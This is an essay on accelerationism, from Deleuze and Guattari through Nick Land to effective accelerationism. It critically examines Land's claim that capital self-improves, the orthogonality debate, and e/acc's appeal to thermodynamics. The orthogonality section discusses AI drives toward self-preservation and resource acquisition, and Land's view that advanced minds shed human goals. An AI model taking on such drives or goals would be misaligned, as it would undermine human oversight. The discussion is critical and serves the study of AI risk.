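# Accelerationism and artificial intelligence: the doctrine, its arguments and its effect on the pace of AI

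## What accelerationism is and how it reached the AI industry

Accelerationism is a family of views which hold that capitalism and technology drive each other's growth, and that people should intensify this process instead of restraining it. The views come from French and British philosophy, and for half a century few people outside universities, art schools and blogs had heard of them. In 2022 a group of pseudonymous Twitter users started a branch called effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack"), which applies the idea to artificial intelligence. Its adherents want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, guided by markets rather than regulators. Accelerationists of every kind want speed, or at least admire it, but they disagree about whether people can direct the process and, if so, which people.

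### From Paris to Warwick

Most histories of accelerationism start with a short passage in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), which the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari wrote after the French student revolt and general strike of May 1968. They argue that capitalism dissolves settled rules about what people may want and do, a process they call deterritorialization. Older societies tied food to sustenance and sex to marriage, but a market turns both into goods that stir up further wants. Deleuze and Guattari also describe the opposite process, reterritorialization, in which capitalism fixes what it has loosened into new forms, chiefly things for sale, so it never reaches the unbound state it tends towards.

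Then they ask which way a revolutionary should go. One option is to withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised poor countries to do. The other is to go further with the market's own movement and "accelerate the process". They credit this phrase to Nietzsche, who had written in a notebook that nobody should try to stop the levelling of European man and that one should even hasten it. A great deal of later theory depends on this short passage, which is more a series of questions than a programme (they ask whether a revolutionary path exists at all) and ends with the remark that we haven't seen anything yet.

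Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, read them as an instruction. He became the leading figure of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a collective of staff and students that included Sadie Plant, Mark Fisher and Iain Hamilton Grant. They read French theory alongside William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, listened to jungle music, and wrote texts that mixed philosophy with science fiction.

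In Deleuze and Guattari's account, capitalism loosens things and then ties them down again. Land kept only the loosening, which left a capital that improves itself without limit. In the essay "Meltdown" he called the end point the technocapital singularity, the moment at which capitalism and technology, as one system, improve themselves faster than people can follow or direct. People do not survive it in his account. He wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future," and he did not intend this as a warning. Fisher described the group's mood as an exuberant anti-politics that celebrated the irrelevance of human agency.

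The CCRU was gone by the early 2000s. The newsletter Ecstatic Integration describes its descent into amphetamines, occult ceremonies and madness, and Land's breakdown and move to China. He worked as a journalist in Shanghai and took up neoreaction, a movement that wants chief executives to run states in place of elected governments. Land had earlier held that nobody could stop capital, which left accelerationists with nothing to campaign for. Vincent Le, who has written several studies of Land, traces his change of view to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments bailed out the banks and Land concluded that states could slow capitalism far more than he had expected. From then on he saw democracy and equality as obstacles to capitalism and wanted them removed.

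### The name, and the left's version

Accelerationism got its name from an opponent, the British critical theorist Benjamin Noys. He used the term in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010) to criticise Deleuze and Guattari and two other French writers of the 1970s, Jean-François Lyotard and Jean Baudrillard. The word had already appeared in Roger Zelazny's science-fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967). Some of the likely targets of Noys's criticism liked the term, and Fisher, who had by then moved to the left, proposed it as the name of a political project. An anthology of Land's essays came out in 2011, followed by a manifesto in 2013 and a reader with texts from Marx onwards in 2014.

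Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams wrote the manifesto, which reversed Land's politics. They granted that capitalism had been the most advanced economic system of its time, but argued that it had since stagnated and now held technology back by devoting talent and machines to trivial products. They criticized the left almost as harshly. They called its attachment to local action, protest and leaderless assemblies "folk politics" and thought it useless against a global system. They proposed to take over what capitalism had built and use it for other ends. One model was Project Cybersyn, a Chilean government's attempt in the early 1970s to manage the national economy through a computer network. They also wanted authority, as long as it was legitimate and under collective control.

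In a 2017 interview with the *Guardian*, Land replied to Srnicek and Williams that it was "a deep theoretical error" to suppose that self-propelling technology can be separated from capitalism. The two sides disagree about a matter of fact, namely what drives technological development. If profit drives it, a society that removes profit also stops the development that Srnicek and Williams want to direct. If it is driven by science, skill and machinery, which profit-seeking employs at present, other institutions could employ them too. From the left, Harrison Fluss and Landon Frim raised a different worry in their book *Prometheus and Gaia* (2022). They found in the philosophers around Srnicek and Williams a programme of endless technological revision of the human being, which they worried neglects the welfare of actual people in much the way Land's does.

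In their next book, *Inventing the Future*, Srnicek and Williams argued for automation, shorter working hours and a universal basic income, and dropped the word "accelerationism". According to Fisher, they had grown tired of readers who took it to mean making capitalism so destructive that people would revolt. Srnicek and Williams had not argued for this, though Marx had made a similar argument in 1848, when he said he would vote for free trade because it hastened the social revolution. Neo-Nazi and white supremacist groups have since used the same word for violence that they hope will bring on social collapse. In *The no-human future* (2026), the philosopher Vincent Lê distinguishes this use from Land's thought.

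In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) defines accelerationism as a cultural movement that embraces technology and abstract thinking to "punch through to a postcapitalist future". This definition fits Srnicek and Williams well. It fits Land's later thought badly, because he wanted more capitalism and nothing after it, and it fits the branch that reached the AI industry worst of all.

### Effective accelerationism

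The earliest known text from the new branch is a May 2022 newsletter by four people with the Twitter names @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. Its origin is slightly unclear, because two of the four soon credited "the original post" to someone called Swarthy, who may be one of the other two. Beff Jezos (the name plays on Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon) announced the movement on Twitter that month as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, he has since conceded that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". Several users asked what e/acc was. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, called its founders "absolutely bonkers".

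The name "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, is a dig at effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find ways to do the most good. Many effective altruists have concluded that advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone, so developers should be cautious. E/acc's founders thought this fear was taking over the technology industry from within, and they call people who hold it "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists.

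A doctrine followed the joke within two months. On 10 July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out what they called a physics-first view in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from thermodynamics, which they read as favouring forms of matter that capture more energy. They extend this to living things, to intelligence, and to firms and states, which they describe as "meta-organisms" competing for resources. They conclude that capitalism is a form of intelligence that serves the growth of civilisation, and that regulation interferes with it. They draw openly on Land. They credit him in a footnote with the view of capitalism as intelligence, and they name the technocapital singularity as the goal they want to reach sooner.

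Land expected the process to dissolve humanity and found the prospect exhilarating. Jezos and bayeslord are more cheerful and expect it to carry intelligence to the stars, but they are less committed to human beings going along than their tone suggests. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and that minds will have to move out of biological bodies to spread through space. They compare attachment to the human form to the old belief that the sun goes round the earth.

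With that, the answers that the branches give on steering can stand side by side.

| Branch | Who or what steers technology | What is left for people to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deleuze and Guattari, 1972 | Nobody; markets set desires loose and then capture them again | Perhaps push the loosening further (they leave it as a question) |
| Land and the CCRU, 1990s | Capital itself | Stop resisting |
| Land as a neoreactionary | Capital, though voters can slow it | Replace elected governments with states that chief executives run |
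| Srnicek and Williams, 2013 | People, through planning and collective institutions | Take over capitalism's technology and redirect it |
| Effective accelerationism, 2022 | Competition in open markets | Build, and keep regulators from directing the result |

Critics have described the e/acc position more harshly than its founders do. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes the aim as speeding up the "replacement and extinction of humanity by machines". This goes beyond what Jezos and bayeslord wrote, which expresses indifference to whether people or machines carry intelligence forward, not a wish for extinction. According to The New Atlantis, both men have also said repeatedly that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, which bayeslord called valuable "reliability engineering". It is unclear how well this fits with the *Notes*, though someone can want reliable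 machines and still be indifferent to whether they replace people.

For its first half-year or so, e/acc was a Twitter joke accompanied by arguments from physics. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the debate over AI risk moved from specialist forums into newspapers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers to humanity, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people signed at once, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. In May, leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. An industry that normally promotes its inventions was, in part, asking to be restrained, and The New Atlantis presents e/acc as a reaction to this. Many of e/acc's new supporters did not work on AI. Public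 anger at technology companies had begun in earnest after the US election of 2016, and after years of it they were glad to hear someone encourage building.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their online profiles. In October 2023 Andreessen also published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which several newspapers read as a statement of the same beliefs. In November OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Many onlookers saw this as a defeat for those who favoured caution, and it gave e/acc a burst of momentum. In December the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned a defence conference against effective accelerationism, which she called "effective acceleration".

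That same month *Forbes* identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. An analysis by the National Center for Media Forensics in Denver had matched Jezos's voice to Verdon's. *Forbes* defended the disclosure as a matter of public interest, and a day later Verdon posted a photograph of himself under his real name. Jezos was e/acc's best-known voice, with some 67,000 followers, and *Forbes* called him its leader in the headline, although the movement calls itself leaderless, as Studio Dirt notes. After the disclosure, outsiders could compare Verdon's career with the views he promoted as Jezos.

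### The TESCREAL classification

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the fight between e/acc and effective altruism hides a family resemblance. Their name for the family is TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism, which wants to lift human beings beyond their biological limits
- extropianism, its libertarian Californian offshoot of the 1990s
- singularitarianism, which looks forward to machines more intelligent than people
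- cosmism, which wants intelligence to spread through space
- rationalism, here an internet community devoted to clear reasoning and preoccupied with AI
- effective altruism
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future

Torres treats e/acc as an extension of this family. Torres's December 2023 Truthdig article, *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, places e/acc and effective altruism an inch apart on a hypothetical map of ideologies five feet square, because followers of both imagine more or less the same future. It places AI ethics, whose researchers study present harms such as biased algorithms and exploited workers, three feet away.

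Some members of these movements have offered some support for this view. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a veteran of the extropian mailing lists writes that e/acc is about everything those lists used to discuss, from nanotechnology and mind uploading to space expansion, and sees no reason not to join. Ecstatic Integration traces the connection back a generation earlier, describing the CCRU's philosophy as a nihilist version of extropianism. Other critics see the same agreement without using the acronym, including Doctorow (2023), who in *The real AI fight* finds the two camps "in vigorous agreement about something genuinely stupid".

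But the members of the family are trying to defeat each other. E/acc's founders chose their name to mock effective altruists. In the *Notes* they contrast their position with "anti-AGI factions of EA" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what a human mind can), and they dismiss strict transhumanism as "awfully anthropocentric". Effective altruists have argued for the regulation and slower AI development that e/acc exists to prevent. Torres acknowledges important differences and says that accelerationists play them up.

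Both sides seem right about different things. The classification is good intellectual history, because the vocabulary, the reading lists and the vision of a galaxy full of minds do have shared origins. But it is a poor guide to what anyone will do when a bill on AI safety comes up for a vote. It would also be useless for working out who changed the pace of AI, since the group includes both the people who wanted a pause and the people who mocked them, so any outcome could be credited to it or blamed on it.

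### Who counts as an accelerationist

Noys, who named the movement, thinks its philosophical form is dead. He opened his November 2025 preface to a new edition of *Malign Velocities* by asking why anyone should still kick the "corpse". He writes that the passions of the 2010s have cooled and that fewer and fewer people defend the position. Noys blames a lack of critical thought about technology. He thinks accelerationists were right to attack the left's fear of machines, but that they mostly just reversed the fear and called the result a theory. He still considers the subject important because disputes over large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have again made it urgent to ask whether machines will replace people and who controls the machines. He also sees e/acc as the movement's return in the upper levels of the corporate world, and as a sign of how well its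 right wing has lasted. Noys had an interest in declaring the movement dead and in saying that it still matters, since he has opposed accelerationism longer than anyone and was introducing a reissue of his own book about it.

If he is right, the doctrine survives with few theorists and a number of rich sympathisers, and it becomes hard to say who holds it, because many people want AI to move faster for other reasons. An investor with shares in AI companies wants speed because delay costs money. A minister who wants to beat a rival country also wants speed, but wants the state to pick the direction and would gladly slow the rival down. E/acc's adherents reject state direction, and Palladium includes in their aims that no party or government should control the process. "Progress studies", which grew out of a 2019 article by the economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison, also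 favours faster innovation, but it is three years older than e/acc and did not develop from it.

A professed accelerationist is a person or organisation that has publicly adopted the label or the doctrine. Some cases are easy to classify. After the 2024 US election, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, welcomed the prospect of less red tape, while Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, spoke of "effective accelerationism" by name. They may have wanted much the same policies, but only Pincus referred to the doctrine, and even his remark falls short of a commitment to it. Opponents often apply the label to other people. A speaker in a Canadian parliamentary committee attributed the "mantra" of effective accelerationism to Andreessen and to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Andreessen had put the abbreviation "e/acc"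 in his own profile, but the remark about LeCun is evidence only of the speaker's opinion of him.

Any claim that accelerationism changed AI depends on whether the doctrine influenced what people did. Suppose an investor calls himself e/acc, puts money into AI companies and lobbies against regulation. The doctrine may have moved him to do this, or he may have invested first and used the doctrine to explain it afterwards. Molly White takes the second view in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, where she calls both e/acc and effective altruism a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's "same old impulses". One way to test her view is to look at what people did before e/acc appeared in May 2022. Andreessen published "Why Software Is Eating the World" in 2011, so his faith in technology cannot have come from Beff Jezos, though the movement may still have made him bolder or given him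 allies. The label can also mean very little. In November 2023 Palladium described it as a fashion among Silicon Valley's Twitter users, and adding it to a profile takes no commitment.

The drawback of the strict definition is that it leaves out people whom accelerationism may well have influenced, such as an engineer who was persuaded by the *Notes* but never told anyone, or an official who picked up the argument second-hand. Nobody can count these people, and a definition loose enough to include them would also include every shareholder.

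## Nick Land's argument that capital improves itself

The founders of e/acc took their idea of capitalism as an intelligence from Nick Land, who had worked on it since the early 1990s. He never set it out as a list of premises. He scattered it over conference papers, essays and blog posts, many of which read more like science fiction than philosophy. Most of the early ones are in Land's *Fanged Noumena*, a collection that Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier edited in 2011. He put the argument most plainly much later, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). Without the science fiction, it goes roughly like this:

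1. Commerce pays for industry, and industry gives commerce more to sell, so each makes the other grow.
2. Whatever speeds up this loop spreads, and whatever slows it down loses ground.
3. Markets act on information that none of the people in them possesses, so the loop already does some of the work of a mind.
4. As the loop grows it needs people less, and their purposes drop out of it.
5. Governments, families and moral codes can delay this but cannot direct it.

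### The loop

Land's vocabulary comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback that the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep the temperature roughly constant, turning the heating off when the room gets too warm. In positive feedback, each change causes more change in the same direction. Land describes modern history as a positive feedback circuit in which commerce and industry "mutually excite each other". A merchant uses his profits to build a mill, the mill's cheap cloth attracts new customers, and their demand justifies a bigger mill. Land dates the start of the process to the Renaissance, when new habits of calculation combined with ocean navigation, in "Meltdown", a paper he gave at Warwick in 1994.

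In "Circuitries" (1992), Land distinguished two kinds of runaway positive feedback. In a short-range runaway, one quantity grows until it burns out, as when a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker howls until the amplifier can go no louder. A long-range runaway changes its own design as it goes, so each round produces something different from what went in. Engineers usually regard positive feedback as a fault, and Land quoted a cybernetics textbook which warns that it destroys the system if left unchecked. He replied that the textbook had confused the two kinds. On his view, capital moved from mills to railways to computers rather than just building more mills, and each move got round a limit that would have stopped the previous arrangement.

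Land's whole theory depends on this reply, but he never explains what makes a runaway process long-range. Many things, including most empires and companies, have redesigned themselves for a while and then stopped growing. Whether a self-improving loop continues depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to get, a relation that economists write as a growth equation. Land gives no reason why each improvement should go on making the next one easier for ever.

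Land argues more convincingly that nobody has to intend any of this. In "Machinic Desire" (1993) he asks what private wish could explain why an investor with ten billion dollars strives to double it. The investor could hardly spend the second ten billion. Land concludes that "greed" is the wrong word, because it treats the investor's position in a circuit as a personal vice. In "Meltdown" he adds that the investing class does well out of capitalism only as long as it obeys the rule of maximising profit. A mill owner who spends his returns on racehorses has less to invest next year than a rival who puts everything back into the business, and after enough years the rival owns the mills, whatever either of them thinks about the process.

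### The market as an intelligence

In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek had given a sober version of the argument's next step. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or switch to something else, though hardly any of them know about the mine. The higher price gives each of them the one fact that matters for their decision. Hayek used the example to argue against central planning, because planners would have to collect all this scattered knowledge in one office and could not.

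Land goes further and calls markets the "immanent intelligence" of production, meaning that the intelligence sits inside the process instead of coming from a planner above it. He compares taking an economy out of the market to removing a person's brain to cure them of false beliefs. If the market thinks, its history is the early life of an artificial mind. In the best-known sentence of "Machinic Desire", he describes capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space" that has to build itself from its enemy's resources.

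The time travel is partly a literary device, though Land and his colleagues also had a theory of "hyperstition", their term for ideas that bring about what they describe. Taken less literally, it means that the loop is easiest to understand by looking at where it is heading, just as a half-built bridge makes sense only to someone who knows about the far bank. In the 2014 essay "Teleoplexy", Land summarized this as "Acceleration is techonomic time." A commentary, *Nick Land's Teleoplexia and Capital*, connects "techonomic" with Nomic, a game in which the players' moves change the rules. The comparison fits Land's idea well, since firms invent things that change the conditions under which all firms compete.

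In "Meltdown" Land contrasted the AI of his day, which ran on hand-written rules and databases, with "connectionist" AI, meaning networks that learn. He expected rule-based AI to improve slowly within fixed limits, and networks to exceed those limits in ways nobody could predict. He was right that networks would overtake rule-based systems. He also claimed that AI would not arrive through a software laboratory, but it more or less did, although the laboratories belonged to companies with a great deal of capital.

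Land's argument requires the market to have an aim, or at least a direction that doesn't come from its participants. Hayek's claim that prices carry knowledge doesn't supply one, because a system can process information without having a goal. Hayek insisted that a market has no purpose of its own and lets people with different purposes get along without having to agree on them. The price of tin, for example, is informative because people want things made of tin.

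The other gap is that price changes tend to correct themselves. When tin becomes expensive, mines open and buyers leave, which brings the price back down. Land saw this, and in "Meltdown" he set aside the economics of equilibrium in favour of increasing returns and lock-in, where a technology gets further ahead because it is already ahead. These effects exist, and in software they can be very strong. But an economy contains both self-correcting and self-reinforcing feedback, and Land assumes that the self-reinforcing kind wins overall without measuring either.

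### Human purposes as drag

In 2017 Land called mankind the "temporary host" of capital and denied that it had ever been capital's master. His reason for "temporary" comes from a theory about the origin of life, which he discusses in "Machinic Desire". The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had suggested that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were crystals in clay. In his account, some of these crystals happened to assemble the components of DNA. The DNA at first depended completely on the clay, then took over more and more of the copying, and finally did without it. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared human beings to the clay, and the machines they have begun to assemble to the DNA.

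Land argues that capital takes over as firms cut their wage bills. A firm counts human work as a cost, so it buys machines that do the same work more cheaply, then breaks the remaining work into smaller steps that are easier to mechanise. Owners lose control too, as shares pass into funds and funds into automatic trading, until human ownership is a formality. "Man is something for it to overcome: a problem, drag," he writes in "Meltdown". Alex Williams, who co-wrote the left's accelerationist manifesto, described in e-flux a "hypnotizing belief that capitalist speed alone" could bring about the singularity.

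The clay story shows what would have to happen before capital could do without people, and how far off that is. DNA could drop the crystals only after it had taken over every part of the copying. Capital still relies on people to buy the goods, repair the machines, write the contracts and obey the courts that enforce them. AI may take over many of these tasks. But people are in a strong position while capital depends on them for nearly all of its reproduction, and Land writes as though the last step had followed automatically from the early ones.

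Land does explain why people fail to use that position. He uses the name "Human Security System" for everything that holds the loop back. It includes armies, police, families, religions and the ordinary sense of being a self with a boundary to defend. He sees all of these as one design repeated at different sizes. He borrows the system's officers from Gibson's *Neuromancer*, where "Turing cops" stop artificial intelligences from becoming too clever. In his account, the system's single rule is that "the outside must pass by way of the inside", which means it admits new things only in forms recognisable within the existing order. Land thinks planning is hopeless for the same reason, since a plan ties the future to what somebody knew in the past.

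By 2017 Land had found a simpler reason why attempts to restrain capital fail. Deliberation takes time, and acceleration leaves less of it. A parliament that needs five years to pass a law cannot regulate an industry that changes every year, so events "increasingly just happen". This argument has force even for readers who reject the rest of Land's work. But it assumes that institutions cannot be made faster or given power to act in advance, and some can. A central bank can change interest rates in an afternoon, and a regulator can require a licence before a product exists.

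### Would a smarter mind keep its goals?

Land also argues against the hope that people could build a very capable intelligence and give it their own purposes. His target is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's stock example is an enormously intelligent machine that cares only about making paperclips. There is no contradiction in the idea, because the machine's intelligence makes it good at getting paperclips and gives it no reason to prefer something else.

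Land thinks this puts values in the wrong place. In a blog post that Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, he defines orthogonality as the claim that "values are transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that they stand outside thought and direct it. He starts from a point his opponents accept, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any advanced AI would try to preserve itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently, because these help with almost any goal. Land thinks these drives are the only real goals. He says that every final value nature has produced is an exaggeration of something that began as a means. Above all, he expects a mind that devotes everything to becoming more intelligent to outcompete one that has to keep stopping to make paperclips.

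Land also offers a thought experiment in which Gandhi can take a pill that will make him vastly more intelligent but may change his values in ways he cannot foresee. He can only think the change through properly once he has taken it. Land holds that refusing is self-defeating, because it means trusting something else over intelligence to judge what is right. But Gandhi could also look for a pill with milder side effects, take a small dose, or first spend some years working out which changes to his values he would consider improvements. Each of these options uses intelligence without requiring him to risk everything he cares about at once.

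The usual reply to the argument from competition is that self-improvement is useful for nearly every goal, so an agent can pursue it hard without valuing it for itself. The paperclip machine would also make itself more intelligent, because a more intelligent machine makes more paperclips. It would even delay making any for a thousand years if that gave it more in the end. Under competition, it would behave the same way as a mind that valued self-improvement for itself. Their behaviour would differ only when the paperclip machine could put resources into paperclips without falling behind.

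Land can answer that there is never any slack, because some rival is always ready to use it. His conclusion therefore needs competition that is both permanent and very tight. If one system wins outright, or several agree to stop racing, there is room for other goals again. His evidence from nature is also a problem for his argument. People did inherit a taste for sugar because it helped their ancestors survive, so a means became an end. But they now eat sugar when it harms them, and they use contraception even though evolution has always selected for reproduction. Long, harsh selection produced minds with their own goals, which often work against what it selected for. If capital is a similar process, one would expect it to produce minds with many different goals.

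Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, took a position between the two in 2024. She distinguishes two forms of orthogonality. The weak form is that a very intelligent agent with any given goal could exist. The strong form is that combining intelligence with a goal involves no extra difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal. Land's alternative to orthogonality was a "diagonal" between intelligence and goals. Taylor found no exact statement of it in his writing, so she offers one, that goals tend to converge on a single point as intelligence rises. She rejects both this view and strong orthogonality. Her own "obliqueness thesis" is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without making all agents want the same thing.

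One of her reasons is that agents state their goals in terms of a picture of the world, and learning changes the picture. Somebody who wants to save souls and then comes to doubt that there are souls has to decide what, if anything, the old goal now means. Taylor knows of no satisfactory method for translating goals from an old picture into a new one. She also thinks that beliefs and values are hard to separate. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent picks the action *a* with the highest sum of P(*w*) × U(*a*, *w*) over all possible worlds *w*. P is the probability the agent gives to a world, and U is how much it values the result of the action there. If we double P for some worlds and halve U in those worlds, every product stays the same, and so does the agent's behaviour. (Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one multiplies all the sums by the same number, which doesn't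 change their order.) If we can't tell beliefs from values by looking at behaviour, it is hard to see how learning could change an agent's beliefs without also changing its values.

Taylor guesses that the truth lies about three degrees from Land's diagonal, but admits that she does not know what the number measures. Her argument partly supports Land's. If she is right, nobody can give a machine today's human values and expect them to stay intact as it becomes far more intelligent. But Land's argument also requires that the machine end up valuing only its own growth, which does not follow from hers.

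### The half of Deleuze and Guattari that Land left out

Land knew that for Deleuze and Guattari capitalism also rebuilds the limits it dissolves. His first published essay, from 1988, was about the conflict between these two movements, in which trade breaks up tribes and families while the nation-state and racial segregation put the barriers back. Mackay and Brassier point out in their introduction to Land's essays that he then expected a militant feminism to bring the release, because women had no stake in the barriers. In his work over the next few years, the market took over this role, and he came to treat the barriers as external to capitalism. In 2017 he called creative destruction "the whole of" capitalism, apart from things that slow it down or partly compensate for it.

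Land's argument depends on whether the state counts as part of the loop. Property law, patents and limited liability are limits that states impose, and without them there would be little capital to accelerate. In the early 1960s the American missile and space programmes were the main customers for integrated circuits, before the chips were cheap enough for anybody else. Land dismissed manned space flight as "a stunt", but it helped to pay for the machines on which his theory depends. A state that does such things is part of the loop, so trying to speed up the loop by removing the state may slow it down.

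Mark Fisher, Land's former colleague in the CCRU, made a similar criticism in his essay "Terminator vs Avatar". He thought Land had mistaken one half of capitalism, its power to dissolve old social forms, for the whole. Fisher argued that capital cannot set aside its human face, because it depends on human wants and has to keep reviving old forms of family, nation and taste to contain what it sets loose. He also denied that the capitalism people live under is a free play of markets. Much of it belongs to near-monopolies, which have every reason to avoid disruption and sell slight variations on what sold before. Spike Art Magazine uses his phrase "boring dystopia" to describe how Land's forecast has come true, with weaker protection for workers and a slow decline in people's ability to think, but no singularity. Srnicek and Williams similarly complained in their manifesto that Land confuses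 speed with acceleration, since a system can move fast without going anywhere new.

Noys, in *Malign Velocities*, treats the speed itself as an ideological fantasy. A company can increase its profits by inventing something, but also by buying its competitors or raising rents, and its balance sheet alone doesn't always show which it has done. Land takes the promotional image of capitalism as a description of how it works, and admires it for the qualities in that image. Lyddon, in *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, quotes Noys's summary of the accelerationist creed, that "the only way out of capitalism is to take it further". The French writers, and Land when he talked of revolution in the 1990s, face the serious question of why more capitalism would lead out of capitalism, but the question doesn't apply to the later Land, who wanted no way out.

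*The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, an academic article in Lithuanian, is more generous to Land. It credits him with following real and important tendencies in capitalism, but doubts that capital can break away from human beings as he says. It also raises the climate crisis as an objection to his idea of a singularity. A process that runs on the Earth's resources may be limited by them, regardless of human timidity.

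### What would count against the theory

Land's argument is hard to answer because he makes it true by definition. He writes that anything able to keep feeding acceleration "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". If a socialist planning agency started to produce new technology faster than any market, he would have to call it capital. If a market economy stagnated, he could blame whatever was restraining it. Such a definition cannot predict what will happen. He also held in "Machinic Desire" that critics had only ever seen "proto-capitalism", so the record of capitalism to date cannot refute him. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), an openly rude polemic, describes positions that immunise themselves against reasons, and on this point the charge is fair.

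The younger Land made riskier claims. "Meltdown" lists dates at which history is supposed to speed up: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The first gap is 256 years and each later gap is half the one before, so even an endless series would total only 512 years, and the dates converge on 2012. (Land calls the curve "logistic", although a logistic curve in mathematics levels off.) Humanity survived 2012. A neural network called AlexNet did win an image-recognition contest that autumn and set off the boom in deep learning, but it is easy to find a notable event in any given year.

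In "Meat" (1995) Land imagined an America in which Coke and Pepsi run the government, the state's share of the economy is under 5 per cent, and income per head grows by 17 per cent a year. This was satire and shouldn't be read as a forecast, but it gives some idea of what runaway growth would look like in ordinary statistics. American income per head has since grown by less than 2 per cent a year on average, and the federal government alone spends about a fifth of national output.

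A proper test of the theory would first need a definition of capital that doesn't mention speed, such as privately owned assets that people use to make a profit. Evidence against the theory would then include a long period in which each new improvement cost more and achieved less, although regulation had not tightened. If public direction repeatedly produced faster technical progress than markets did, that would show that politics does not only slow progress down. An AI system that made itself much more capable, in open competition with others, while still pursuing the goal its makers had given it would be a direct counterexample to Land's claim about minds.

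## The argument from thermodynamics

Land built his conclusion about capital into a definition, so no evidence can count against it. Beff Jezos and bayeslord appeal to physics, which at least gives readers something to check. Their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* runs roughly like this:

1. When an outside source of energy drives matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
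2. Living things do this well, and more copies do it faster, so physics favours replication and evolution.
3. Intelligence speeds it up again, because it finds patterns that lead to resources.
4. Firms, states and capitalism as a whole continue the same process on a larger scale.
5. The universe therefore favours futures with larger and more intelligent civilisations that use more energy.
6. People should follow this "will of the universe" and help it along.

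Only the last step tells anyone what to do.

### Entropy, free energy and the Kardashev scale

Entropy measures how many arrangements of atoms would look the same to somebody who can't see atoms. Milk stirred into coffee has more entropy than milk floating on top, because far more arrangements of the molecules look evenly mixed. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system practically never falls. The law determines the direction of change but not its speed. Burning a lump of coal would raise the world's entropy, for example, but the coal can lie in a cellar for a century without burning.

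Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. At a fixed temperature and volume it equals *E* − *TS*, where *E* is the energy, *T* the temperature and *S* the entropy. Hot steam in a cold room can push a piston. Once the steam has cooled to room temperature, all the energy still exists but can no longer do work. *Straightforward quantum-mechanical derivation of the Crooks fluctuation theorem and the Jarzynski equality* (2012) describes the difference in free energy between two states as the minimum work needed to get from one to the other. Any work beyond that minimum is dissipated as heat into the surroundings. An animal that eats grass and gives off heat is turning free energy into entropy, so Jezos and bayeslord start from a real physical process.

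They want civilisation to do the same "at grander and grander scales". Accelerationists usually measure this with a classification that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 in a paper on the search for alien radio signals. A Type I civilisation uses all the power available to its planet, a Type II all the power of its star, and a Type III all the power of its galaxy. Haqq-Misra (2024) points out that projections based on this classification often assume continuous exponential growth and expansion across the galaxy. The classification therefore isn't evidence that civilisations grow this way.

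### A process and its reverse

The word "exponentially" in the *Notes* goes back to a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*. It holds even for systems that an outside force pushes very far from equilibrium. Imagine filming every atom during some process and then running the film backwards. The laws of motion allow both films, and Crooks's relation compares their probabilities:

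P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(Q / kT)

Q is the heat that the forward process releases into its surroundings, T is their temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The outside force must also run backwards in the reverse process. A process that releases 10 kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

For everyday objects the ratio becomes enormous. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong that examines e/acc's physics, uses billiards as an illustration. Friction turns a ball's motion into heat in the cloth, and for the reverse to happen the atoms of the cloth would have to return all of that heat as a push on the ball. A 170-gram ball that starts at two metres a second releases about a third of a joule. The odds against the reverse are then N to one, where N is a number with about 36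 billion billion digits.

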